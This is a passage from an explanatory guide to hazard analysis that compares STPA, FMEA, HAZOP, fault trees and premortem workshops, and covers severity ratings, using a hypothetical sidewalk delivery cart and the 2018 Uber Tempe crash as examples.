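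The 5% is an assumption for this example, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. If the true share is 1%, the rate falls to 1 in a million. A third identical sensor would hardly change the result, because mud that covers two sensors will probably cover three. The company would do better to give the sensors separate power supplies, or to replace one with a type that still works when dirty.

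The calculation for independent failures also assumes that somebody notices a failed sensor within the hour. Song (2012), in *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*, lists "exposure time", the period during which a part can fail, among the factors that strongly affect a fault tree's result. If nobody checks the sensors for 100 hours, each has about a 1 in 100 chance of failing in that period, and the chance of losing both is about 1 in 10,000. That averages 1 in a million per hour, 100 times the original figure, even with no common cause.

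Duplicate equipment has failed in accidents because the duplicates shared weaknesses. Leveson cites the Macondo oil well, where the blowout preventer should have sealed the well, but problems with its design and maintenance undermined its duplicate protections.

Two copies of the same program are the extreme case of failures with a common cause. If the cart carried two computers running the same software, both would receive the report of a toddler, apply the same rule and dismiss her as blowing leaves. For an error in the program, the share of failures with a common cause is close to 100%, so the second copy gives almost no protection. A second computer is still worth having in case one loses power or its memory chip fails, but it doesn't justify multiplying two small probabilities of a software error together.

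Having separate teams write the two programs may catch a mistake that only one team makes. But if the specification they share requires ignoring any object seen for less than half a second, both programs will ignore the child who steps out in front of the cart. To guard against this, the company needs a different kind of safeguard, such as a bumper switch that cuts the motor on contact.

### HAZOP: changing one word at a time

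HAZOP began in the chemical industry. The team divides the plant into sections, such as a length of pipe or a tank, and states what each is meant to do. It then pairs guide words with properties, so "no" and "flow" give "no flow", and "more" and "pressure" give "too much pressure". For each deviation, the team discusses the causes, the consequences and whether the existing protection is good enough. According to Sulaman and colleagues, five or six people from different disciplines usually do this under a leader. Teikari expects the meetings to take several weeks.

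The same procedure works for information. The cart is meant to send its remote operator live images of its surroundings, and a HAZOP team might write the following about that function.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No images arrive | The cart loses its signal | The operator can't tell whether it is safe to resume |
| Late | Images arrive three seconds late | The network is busy | The cart is five metres further on than it appears |
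| Part of | Images arrive from only one side | The software drops data to save capacity | The operator assumes that the other side is clear |
| Reverse | Left and right are swapped | A technician enters the wrong setting after a repair | The operator steers towards the road |
| Other than | The images come from another cart | The server mixes up two connections | The operator steers one cart while watching another |

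The last row is the most valuable because an engineer who asks only how the link could fail will probably think of lost and delayed images, but may not think of perfect images from the wrong cart. An STPA team could find the same problem in its fourth step, when it looks for reasons the operator might give an unsafe command. The HAZOP team finds it more directly because it examines the images themselves.

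Software specialists have adapted HAZOP's guide words for their own work. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) use five: omission, commission (acting when no action is needed), early, late and value. Their two-armed robot supports patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, which staff can't do because of the radiation. They applied the guide words to the robot's technical functions and the steps of the procedure, and used STPA to find unsafe actions that arise from how people use the robot. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, rather than from broken components.

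The first four of those guide words closely resemble the types of unsafe command in STPA, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the two methods as rivals. The larger difference is that the team applies the words to commands in STPA and to any flow or service in HAZOP.

HAZOP can take a lot of time. Teikari describes a Korean project to build a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. For the most serious hazard, a failure to shut the reactor down when necessary, the team had a checklist of 20 questions for each of 19 software modules, or 380 questions in all. One answer showed that the module that reacts to low coolant flow handled an impossible sensor reading correctly, but only after finishing all its other calculations. The team rated this as harmless to safety but poor for operation, and recommended moving the check to the front.

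HAZOP is weakest when the intended function is wrong or missing. The team can examine what happens if the cart's images arrive late, because the design includes images. But if the designers never thought to tell the operator that a sensor was dirty, the diagram has no such message for the team to apply a guide word to. Someone in the meeting may still notice the gap, but the procedure does little to prompt them.

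### Comparing the methods

Methods are hard to compare because nobody has a complete list of a product's dangers to check their results against. Researchers have to compare the methods' results with each other or with an accident that happened later.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) came closest to a proper experiment in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group applied all three methods, using each on a different system: train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours to apply it.

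| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Coverage | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

"Recall" here means the number of software safety requirements that students found with one method, as a share of those found by any group. A danger that every group missed therefore doesn't affect the score. The three figures add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers counted each group's requirements separately, with little or no allowance for overlap. If so, a group could raise its score by splitting one requirement into two or adding some that hardly mattered.

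"Coverage" is the share of requirement types, such as those about missing input or missing feedback, that an analysis includes. This measure favours STPA because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took some of the types from Leveson's own classification of what goes wrong in a control loop, and the students using STPA had just learned to look for those problems.

The differences in recall were statistically significant, but they are based on three results for each method, all from beginners. STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA on average, but the students still listed about a tenth more requirements per minute with it. They found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write down more software requirements with STPA. It provides little evidence about experts, or about whether the extra requirements would prevent an injury.

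Sulaman and colleagues reached a less favourable result for STPA with a system much like the cart's. The system detects obstacles in front of a car, warns the driver and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen those results, used FMEA and found 21. They estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

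Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched something on the STPA list and eight did not. One of those eight was a software defect that stops the driver from taking over the brakes, which tied for the highest risk score in the FMEA. Another was an attacker who sends false measurements to the system. Only the STPA list included unwanted braking after a false collision signal. The published total of hazards unique to STPA is nine, but the researchers' list of matches shows eleven, because two broad STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower ones from the FMEA.

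STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for lost and delayed signals. But FMEA was about as good at finding software hazards, which contradicts the common claim that older methods can't find them. Neither analyst found any hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, and the lists support this conclusion.

Song found even less practical advantage for STPA at the Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario. Engineers had already applied FMEA and fault trees to the computers that shut down its reactors. Song used STPA on one function, which shuts a reactor down when its power rises too high, and found more failure modes and causes than the original FMEA. None of the additions was significant, and other safety studies had already dealt with them. Song worked from a single design document and had to leave some causes undecided, so a better-informed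 analyst might have found more. Still, the result suggests that STPA may add little to a product that several careful teams have already examined.

The most striking result in favour of STPA comes from a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, which Leveson describes. It concerned a fertiliser plant's system for removing carbon dioxide. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team examined the system and produced 436 actions, but missed the need to cut off a valve supplying seal gas whenever a reactor called the methanator shut down. That omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team then analysed the same design, using only information from before the plant opened and knowing nothing about the fire. According to Leveson, it found the fire's causes and the corrective actions with less than half the people and time that the HAZOP had needed.

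This is a better test than a classroom exercise, because both teams were experts and the danger was real. The design lacked a safety function, which is the sort of danger HAZOP should struggle to identify. However, the researchers chose a plant where an accident had already followed a HAZOP. If the HAZOP team had identified the valve requirement, there might have been no fire and no reason for the study, so HAZOP had little chance of doing better than STPA. Leveson's account also gives no count of the STPA team's recommendations, or of useful HAZOP findings that the STPA team missed.

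John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, appears to have co-written the study, though her reference list jumbles the authors' names. His interest in STPA wouldn't make the finding false, but it would make an independent repetition more important. A comparison on one plant can show that an expert HAZOP team may miss a serious requirement and that an STPA team can find it without a hint. To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to apply both methods to many designs before anyone knows which will have accidents.

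Sulaman and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier research, because people involved in developing STPA had carried out the comparisons with FMEA and similar methods. In one of these, on procedures for aircraft changing altitude over the ocean, the STPA analysts listed 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official documents. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also rates STPA above an alternative, functional hazard analysis, where engineers start from the ways each function could fail. Sulaman and colleagues also describe an older experiment that compared FMEA with a newer method, "misuse cases", which are short stories about how a system might go wrong in use. FMEA was better at finding failures in a system's inner workings, but worse at finding problems with its users.

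### Two teams, two lists

All these comparisons have difficulty separating the effect of the method from the effect of the person using it. If one person uses FMEA and another uses STPA, their lists may differ mainly because of the people.

A test at two hospitals in one British health trust suggests how large that effect can be. A team of staff at each hospital carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the treatment into much the same five steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each team then listed 50 ways the treatment could go wrong, but only 17 appeared on both lists. They also rated the dangers very differently, so the two hospitals would have spent their money on different fixes.

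The two hospital teams used the same method, but their lists overlapped less than the FMEA and STPA lists that Sulaman and colleagues compared. The hospital teams matched on 17 out of 50, while 13 of the 21 FMEA hazards had a match in the STPA list. The subjects are too different for an exact comparison, and a team that writes longer and more detailed lists will have fewer matches. Even so, when one analyst finds a particular hazard and another misses it, the hospital result makes it hard to credit the difference to STPA or FMEA.

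Teams can overlook possible failures even when they agree. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined whether FMEA results were valid. A researcher's observations confirmed that the two teams had described the process of care accurately. But other health workers identified failures that both teams had missed, and both had left out the type of failure that staff reported most often. Checking the hospital's incident reports could have corrected that omission. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that earlier research had found low reliability in some of these methods.

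None of the comparisons above gave the same design to two separate STPA teams, so they don't show that FMEA is less consistent than STPA. Song expects that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different causes, depending on how well they understand the system. STPA's four fixed types of unsafe command may make teams more consistent, but a shared framework doesn't guarantee agreement, since the two hospital teams disagreed even though they had agreed on the steps.

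### Choosing a method for each question

There is too little evidence to rank the methods, but they suit different questions, so it is sounder to choose by the question to be answered. They also require different information, so some can be started earlier than others.

| Question | Method | What the team needs first | Example from the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which commands could hurt someone even if every part works? | STPA | A sketch of who controls what | The software waits for both sensors to agree before it brakes |
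| How could this flow or function differ from what the designers intended? | HAZOP | A diagram of the flows or functions | The operator receives images from another cart |
| What happens if this part fails? | FMEA | A list of parts and their purposes | A loose cable leaves the software with an old reading |
| Which combinations of faults could cause this accident, and how often? | Fault tree | A detailed design, plus failure rates if the team wants numbers | Mud disables both sensors |
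| What could follow from this one fault? | Event tree | A list of the safeguards that should respond | A sensor fails, and the operator may or may not notice |

An event tree works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The team starts with one event, such as a failed sensor, and draws branches for each safeguard working or failing. For the cart, one branch ends with the operator stopping it in time and another with an injury. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), which deals with ships controlled from land, describes event trees and fault trees as complementary.

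The cart's builders should start with STPA, because they can do it while the design is still a sketch and easy to change. Once they have chosen the parts, they should do an FMEA on those that could contribute to an injury, such as the brakes, sensors, lid lock and their wiring. HAZOP is worth the meeting time for the links between the cart, the operator and the server, where information can go wrong in many ways. They can limit fault trees to the few worst accidents and give shared causes as much attention as the failure rates of individual parts. A team building something with little software and many moving parts could reasonably start with FMEA instead.

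The Korean reactor project combined methods in a similar way. Its engineers used a system-level FMEA to identify three hazards to which the software could contribute. They then used HAZOP to find the suspect areas of the program, and fault trees to locate the exact errors in its logic. Each analysis reduced the work for the next, which is a good reason to combine methods. Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, also considers combining methods for automatic emergency brakes.

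If the company can afford only one more analysis, it should consider having different people analyze the same design rather than paying for a different method. The second team should work without seeing the first team's list and should include someone who repairs the carts or answers complaints about them. In the hospital study, the second team added 33 possible failures to the first team's 50. Nobody has shown how many of those 33 would have harmed a patient, but the first team could not assess them because it had not thought of them.

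## Imagining harm through scenarios

Neither a control diagram of the cart nor a parts list shows that a child might climb onto the lid for a ride, and the child could get hurt without any part failing. To find dangers like this, teams start from people and places instead of the design, and make up stories in which the product injures somebody. Most engineers find this hard to do with something they have spent a year building, so several exercises exist to prompt them.

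### Exercises that prompt a team

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone then writes down reasons alone, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention, and the group shares them one at a time. *The premortem*, an online chapter about the technique, retells one of Klein's examples, a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had been silent revealed that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help, but had been reluctant to mention it.

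The Norwegian researchers Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl developed misuse cases around 2000 for software security. A use case describes how someone uses a product for its purpose, such as "the recipient unlocks the lid and takes out her parcel". For a misuse case, the team picks a person who wants something the designers don't want and writes out the steps that person would take. The team then notes which ordinary use the misuse threatens and what new function might prevent it. The person need not be a criminal, and could be a teenager who boxes the cart in to see what it does.

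Team members can also play bystanders, who never chose to have anything to do with the product. This helps because designers usually picture customers, and most of the people the cart could hit are not customers.

Consequence scanning, which the British think tank Doteveryone published in 2019, is a shorter exercise for teams that change their product often. Each time they plan a feature, they list its intended and unintended consequences. They then sort the unwanted ones into those they will act on, those they can only influence and those they will monitor. The cart company could do this before each large software update, when there is no time for a full workshop.

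### A three-hour session on the cart

The plan below adapts one in EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide from a group of contractors at US nuclear sites. Nine people attend: the project manager, a software engineer, the technician who repairs the carts, a remote operator, the person who answers complaints, a security tester, a blind pedestrian, a teacher from a school on the route, and a "wild card", EFCOG's name for an experienced person from outside the project. A facilitator runs the session and someone else takes notes. The company should pay the attendees who don't work for it.

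| Minutes | What happens | What the note-taker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | The project manager explains the route and shows everyone a real cart | The places, times of day and people on the route |
| 20–25 | The facilitator announces: "A year from now, one of our carts has killed someone. How did it happen?" | Nothing yet |
| 25–45 | Everyone writes stories in silence | One card per story: who, where, and what led to the injury |
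| 45–85 | Each person in turn reads out one story, until none are left | A numbered list on the wall |
| 85–95 | Break | |
| 95–135 | Small groups act out a child, a blind pedestrian and a thief around the cart | New stories, each with the assumption it breaks |
| 135–165 | The whole group matches each story to a hazard, and names something the company could have done differently | Links to the hazard list, and any new hazards |
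| 165–180 | Each person puts stickers on the three stories that worry them most | The votes, and the name of the person who will follow up each story |

The facilitator has to mention a death, because engineers who hear only that "the project failed" will probably write about blown budgets, missed deadlines and lawsuits, the failures EFCOG has its teams imagine. EFCOG ends the silent writing when fewer than a fifth of the people are writing at any one time. Having each person read out one story prevents the first speaker from covering everyone else's.

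The group playing the child might begin with a six-year-old who weighs 20 kg and sits on the lid while the cart waits at a kerb. Both obstacle sensors cover the path ahead, so the software detects no obstacle and starts the cart. The cart and child together weigh 70 kg, so with the same braking force the cart needs about 1 metre to stop instead of 0.7. The child could also fall under a wheel at any speed. None of the five hazards on the STPA list covers this, so the team adds H-6: the cart moves while a person is on it [L-1].

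In the next story, a blind woman with a long cane walks towards the cart, which stops as its designers intended. The electric cart makes no sound when stationary, and her cane slides underneath it, so she falls over the lid. In another version, her cane touches the cart, but it fills the pavement, so she steps into the road to get round it. The engineers had considered a stopped cart safe, at least when it was off the road. The team adds H-7: the cart stands where a person can't detect it or get past it [L-1].

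Something similar has happened. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, described in *CityLab* how a delivery robot had stopped on the dropped kerb she needed to get off a busy road, leaving her in the road as the traffic lights were about to change. The university paused its trial of the robots.

The thief tricks a remote operator into revealing her password, takes over a cart, steers it to his van and unlocks the lid. The security tester wrote this as a story about stolen parcels, but the technician remembers that in remote mode the software leaves braking to the operator. The thief is steering by delayed images on his phone and has no reason to look out for pedestrians, so the theft could also injure someone. The STPA table covers remote takeover at the wrong moment but not by the wrong person, because the control diagram is based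 on the assumption that only an operator can send the command.

### What the premortem experiments measured

In a 1989 experiment, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. As *The premortem* explains, the researchers did not judge whether the reasons were any good. Someone who writes 13 reasons instead of 10 may have found three more dangers or may have split one into four. Advocates of premortems nevertheless often cite the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to foresee problems. Klein's article reports that the technique "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and EFCOG claims an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks.

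Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the full exercise on 178 university students, who assessed a plan for a campus lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its drawbacks, or its advantages and drawbacks. They also regained the most confidence after suggesting solutions. This effect is useful for a team that is too sure of its design. But the students could have become less confident without finding any more problems, and regaining confidence would be dangerous if their solutions didn't work.

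Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar loss of confidence among 53 students working with a cybersecurity plan. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the exercise alone or in groups made no significant difference. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the method led to better ideas, but they report only ratings of confidence and understanding, which can't support that conclusion.

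The best evidence about finding dangers comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Some teams used a premortem and the others used ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both original and plausible, and more often identified rare, severe problems that the engineers on the real project had missed. This is close to what the cart's builders want to know, since the experiment involved professionals, a physical product and a real history to check against. However, it tested only one scenario, with about 20 teams.

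A premortem can also give people an excuse for failure. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams (*Problems with Premortems*, 2021). Imagining failure reduced their overconfidence, but they blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as weather and bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results than people who hadn't imagined failure. The participants were individuals working online, not engineers responsible for a product, but the cart's team could easily do the same by blaming vandals, rain and the phone company. The session plan therefore has the group name something the company could have done differently in every story.

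Engineers don't always act on what they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, yet few teams simplified their designs. Army cadets, however, committed fewer fouls in timed exercises when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military review, and they took no longer.

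EFCOG provides the largest set of practical results. In 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, teams listed 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, and a session took about three hours. Of the 425 risks that went into project registers, 74% came from premortems and 26% from later reviews, which used checklists and covered one project stage at a time. The later reviews found serious risks in roughly the same proportion as the premortems. These figures show that a company shouldn't rely on a premortem alone. EFCOG concludes that premortems are far more efficient than other techniques, but gives no comparable timings for the others.

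### Working with the people who could be hurt

Someone who plays a blind pedestrian for forty minutes will still miss things that a blind person knows. In *ECHO* (2025), volunteers and language models read short scenarios and chose which harms each person in them might suffer. Some chose violence when the scenario contained none, and the researchers accept that such judgements can't replace the knowledge of people who live or work in those roles. The cart company should therefore invite such people while it can still change the design.

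People asked to imagine harm need something concrete to react to. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services (2026)*, researchers used comic strips in workshops with people who use mental-health services and the "peer specialists" who support them. The comics showed possible uses of language models, the risks and some ways to reduce them. When people were still unsure what a language model was, the researchers demonstrated one. The equivalent for the cart is to let people walk around it, touch it and block its way on a closed pavement.

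Members of the public can also suggest who should act. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI (2025)*, people read stories about harm from AI in the media, then named a person or organisation that could have prevented it and the action to take. They produced 228 different pairs. The researchers had GPT-4 write the stories because human writers tended to mix several harms. A single clear harm makes answers easier to sort, but real accidents often combine several, as when a thief takes remote control of the cart and causes a collision.

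A workshop can still go wrong if the company invites one blind person and treats her as representative of all blind people. Someone with a guide dog would encounter the cart differently from someone who uses a long cane or has some remaining sight. The participant also cannot be expected to know what the software does after it loses its signal, so the engineers have to explain that before she can tell them what it would mean for her.

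### Using language models as prompts

In 2023 and 2024, researchers began using language models to help people think of possible harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used a grid with the people a system affects down one side and its possible errors along the top. For each cell, a program wrote the start of a story, such as one asking the reader to imagine being a job applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected. Crowd workers and GPT-3 then finished it. This produced 4,113 possible harms for five systems, including ones for hiring and for diagnosing disease. The crowd workers and GPT-3 suggested about the same number of distinct harms, but of different types, so the combined list was more varied than either alone.

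In any workshop, it would help to address participants as "you" in the story and to make clear how people would use the system's output. Crowd workers seemed more engaged when the story was about them than when it described someone else. When the use of the output was unclear, they tended to write about bad uses of the system rather than the consequences of those uses. The nine specialists who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed, but warned that the method might replace the work of imagining harms with the demanding work of reviewing imagined harms.

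In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether a tool that suggests possible harms teaches people to think of more harms themselves. The tool showed news of past incidents and model-written examples of users, bystanders and harms. At Google, 42 people listed the possible harms of an email summariser, practised on another product with the full tool, a simpler version or a written guide, then listed the harms of an article summariser unaided. Those who had used the full tool listed 2.4 more harms on average than before, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3 more. Those who had used the guide showed no improvement.

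The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly. The seven raters who judged them agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, so the ratings could have hidden a real change in either direction. But before using the tool, most people started with how the software might fail, much as in an FMEA. Afterward, more of them started with who would use the product and for what.

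More recent studies have tested this kind of help in teams and with real incidents. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) held ten workshops with 54 people. AI help improved the quality of the teams' work on a chatbot companion, but made little difference for software that allocates kidneys to transplant patients. The researchers suspect that models help less where a task needs deep expertise, which is plausible, but the two products differ in many other ways. The teams used the AI least when they were first thinking of ideas, and preferred asking it for help to being interrupted. At the cart session, this would mean not using the model during the silent writing, then asking it for people or places that nobody had mentioned.

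*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches a new product against 2,034 recorded incidents by comparing features such as its technology, users and setting. For a digital wallet, the program suggested an incident in which users of a chat service could see other people's private conversations. This match is useful because the two products belong to different industries but could fail in the same way. In 86% of comparisons, GPT-4o judged the program's suggestions more relevant than those from a simple text search. But GPT-4o had also produced the scores used to train the program, which gives the program an advantage on this measure. One of the researchers separately judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

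The 21 people who tried *RiskLens* rated their risk plans higher afterwards on all eleven scales. These ratings may not mean that the plans were better, because there was no control group and most people who spend an hour improving a plan will think it has improved. Nobody has yet shown that any of these tools prevents injuries.

### The scenario grid in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (2022) is the international standard for dangers that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor can't cope with low sun or the designers overlooked a situation. It also covers misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the makers know about them. A cart on a pavement may fall outside its scope, but this way of sorting scenarios works equally well for one.

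| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult stands in the path and the cart stops | A child steps out 1.4 metres ahead and the software ignores her for half a second |
| Unknown | Confetti from a wedding blows across the sensors, and the cart copes | Until the workshop, a child riding on the lid |

The makers have to shrink both hazardous boxes until the remaining risk is acceptable. Workshops and analysis move scenarios from unknown to known. The makers can then change the design to make a known scenario safe, and confirm it with a test. To find scenarios that nobody has imagined, they have to try the product in many different conditions and see what surprises them.

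"Unknown" here means unknown to the people doing the analysis. Many people outside the company may already know about the scenario, as a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, showed.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h. The car could have stopped in about 27 metres at the maximum braking the software allowed.

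The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, switching between them several times. Each time the category changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

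The software registered that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer stop in time, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften a crash it couldn't avoid. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's own automatic braking whenever its computer was driving. The company relied on the person in the driving seat, who had been looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

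The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and its poor supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. Whether anyone at Uber had considered people crossing outside a crosswalk and set the matter aside is a separate question. If they had, the scenario was known and hazardous, and the company was responsible for a decision rather than for failing to imagine the scenario.

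The scenario was not obscure. About three in four pedestrians killed on US roads that year were away from a junction. Where Herzberg crossed, the central reservation had a brick-paved area and signs telling people to use a crossing about 110 metres away. Somebody playing a pedestrian there would probably have tried the short way across. This is easier to say after the accident, and a workshop can produce hundreds of stories that never happen. But this one needed no unusual behaviour, and the one-second delay would have been questionable in any story with a person in the road. The cart's half-second filter for blowing leaves has the same purpose and weakness.

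### When to stop

A team can always invent another scenario, so it needs a way to tell how many hazards it has missed. One way is to have two groups work separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first group finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards.

The first group found 20 of the second group's 30, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards there are, then its 40 hazards are two-thirds of the total, which must be about 60:

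40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

About ten hazards would therefore remain unfound. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next. With numbers this small, chance makes the estimate uncertain, and the true total could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70 even if the method's assumptions hold.

The larger problem is that the calculation assumes every hazard is equally easy to find and the groups are independent, so that a hazard missed by one group is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Groups from the same company tend to miss the same things. If there were another 30 hazards that neither group could have found, because nobody in either group is blind, uses a wheelchair or has ever tried to steal anything, the two lists and the estimate of 60 would not change, but the true total would be 90.

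Obvious hazards cause an error in the same direction. Perhaps any group would list the 20 shared hazards, such as hitting someone or running into the road. In that case, the first group found 20 less obvious hazards and the second found 10, with none in common. Two lists with no overlap give no upper limit on how many hazards both groups missed, so the reassuring estimated total of 60 would depend entirely on the obvious ones.

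The two hospital teams' FMEA lists had 50 entries each, 17 of which appeared on both. The same calculation suggests a total of about 147 possible failures, of which the teams had found 83. That was a good reason to keep looking, but comparing the lists could not have revealed the common type of failure that both teams had missed. The estimate can also be too high if the groups divide the product between them or describe the same hazard so differently that nobody matches the entries.

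A small overlap is therefore a good reason to continue, but the team shouldn't stop just because the overlap is large. Before stopping, the cart's team should hold another session with different people, such as a wheelchair user, a night-shift operator and a street cleaner, and check its list against complaints and accidents involving similar machines. It can stop for the time being when these steps add new stories but no new hazards. For example, if the street cleaner describes a jet of water pushing the cart sideways into the road, that is only another way to reach H-2. A child on the lid was a new hazard, and a session that finds a new hazard should be followed by another session. The team should also reread the list once the carts are in use. The US weather service handout *pre mortem* recommends doing this every three to four months, so that people recognise a problem when it begins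 to appear.

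## Rating hazards and deciding what to fix first

The cart's team now has seven hazards and perhaps 200 accounts of how they could arise, more than it can deal with before the launch. Most teams score each hazard and start with the highest scores. The arithmetic is simple, but the scores depend on judgements about people, especially how quickly they will react. Boeing misjudged how quickly airline pilots would react, which contributed to two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

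### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 is the international standard for electronic and software faults in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it rate each combination of malfunction and situation, such as brakes failing on a wet motorway, in three ways.

| Rating | What engineers judge | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly the malfunction would hurt people | S1: light or moderate injuries; S2: severe injuries that people probably survive; S3: injuries that may well kill |
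| Exposure | How much of its operating time the vehicle spends in that situation | E1: almost none; E2: under 1%; E3: 1% to 10%; E4: over 10% |
| Controllability | How many of the people involved could avoid the harm | C1: at least 99%; C2: 90% to 99%; C3: under 90% |

The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. The standard uses a table to assign the level, but adding the three digits gives the same result. A sum of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough. Loss of braking on all wheels is typically rated D, while faulty tail lights are typically rated A.

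Engineers assume the malfunction has happened instead of estimating how often it will. The resulting level determines how strictly they must design and test the system to prevent it.

The standard doesn't cover delivery carts, but the cart's team can borrow the method. Suppose the software fails to brake for a person in the cart's path. A 50 kg cart at walking pace could knock down an elderly man and break his hip, so the team chooses S2. The cart spends far more than a tenth of its time near people, which makes the exposure E4. It has no driver, and the remote operator needs about three seconds to stop it, so only the pedestrian can prevent the collision. If fewer than nine in ten people would get out of the way, the rating is C3, the total is 9 and the software needs level C.

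An engineer on the team might object that most adults can easily step aside for something moving at 6 km/h. If at least nine in ten would, the rating is C2, the total falls to 8 and level B is enough. Moving from B to C adds more cost than any other step, so a manager would have good reason to prefer the engineer's rating. But the choice between B and C could depend on whether 89 or 90 people in 100 would step aside, which nobody on the team knows.

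They could learn something from an experiment. If exactly 90% of people could avoid the cart, the chance that 29 in a row would do so is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. A test in which all 29 volunteers stepped clear would therefore be fairly good evidence for C2, but only for people like the volunteers, who would be expecting a cart and would not include toddlers or anyone with their back turned.

The exposure rating has a different weakness. It averages over the cart's operating hours, which makes a danger that affects few people look small, even if each of them faces it daily. Suppose the team stretches the method to cover the blind woman who falls over a stopped cart, although nothing has malfunctioned. The cart probably spends less than 1% of its time near blind pedestrians, so the exposure rating is E2. Combined with S2 and C3, that gives a level of only A. But the woman may meet a cart every time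 she leaves home.

### Risk priority numbers

An FMEA team usually scores severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number.

Suppose a loose sensor cable could lead to a death but is rare and fairly easy to find in testing. It scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. A lid hinge that wears and rattles scores 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. A team that starts with the highest score would fix the hinge before the cable.

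This happens because the scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks makes little sense. The severity scores imply that a death is only two and a half times as bad as a rattling lid. A small change in one score can also change the order. If the team scored the cable 3 for occurrence instead of 2, its total would rise to 90 and it would overtake the hinge. Many companies require action only above some threshold, often 100, which gives a busy team an incentive to lower one of the scores by a point.

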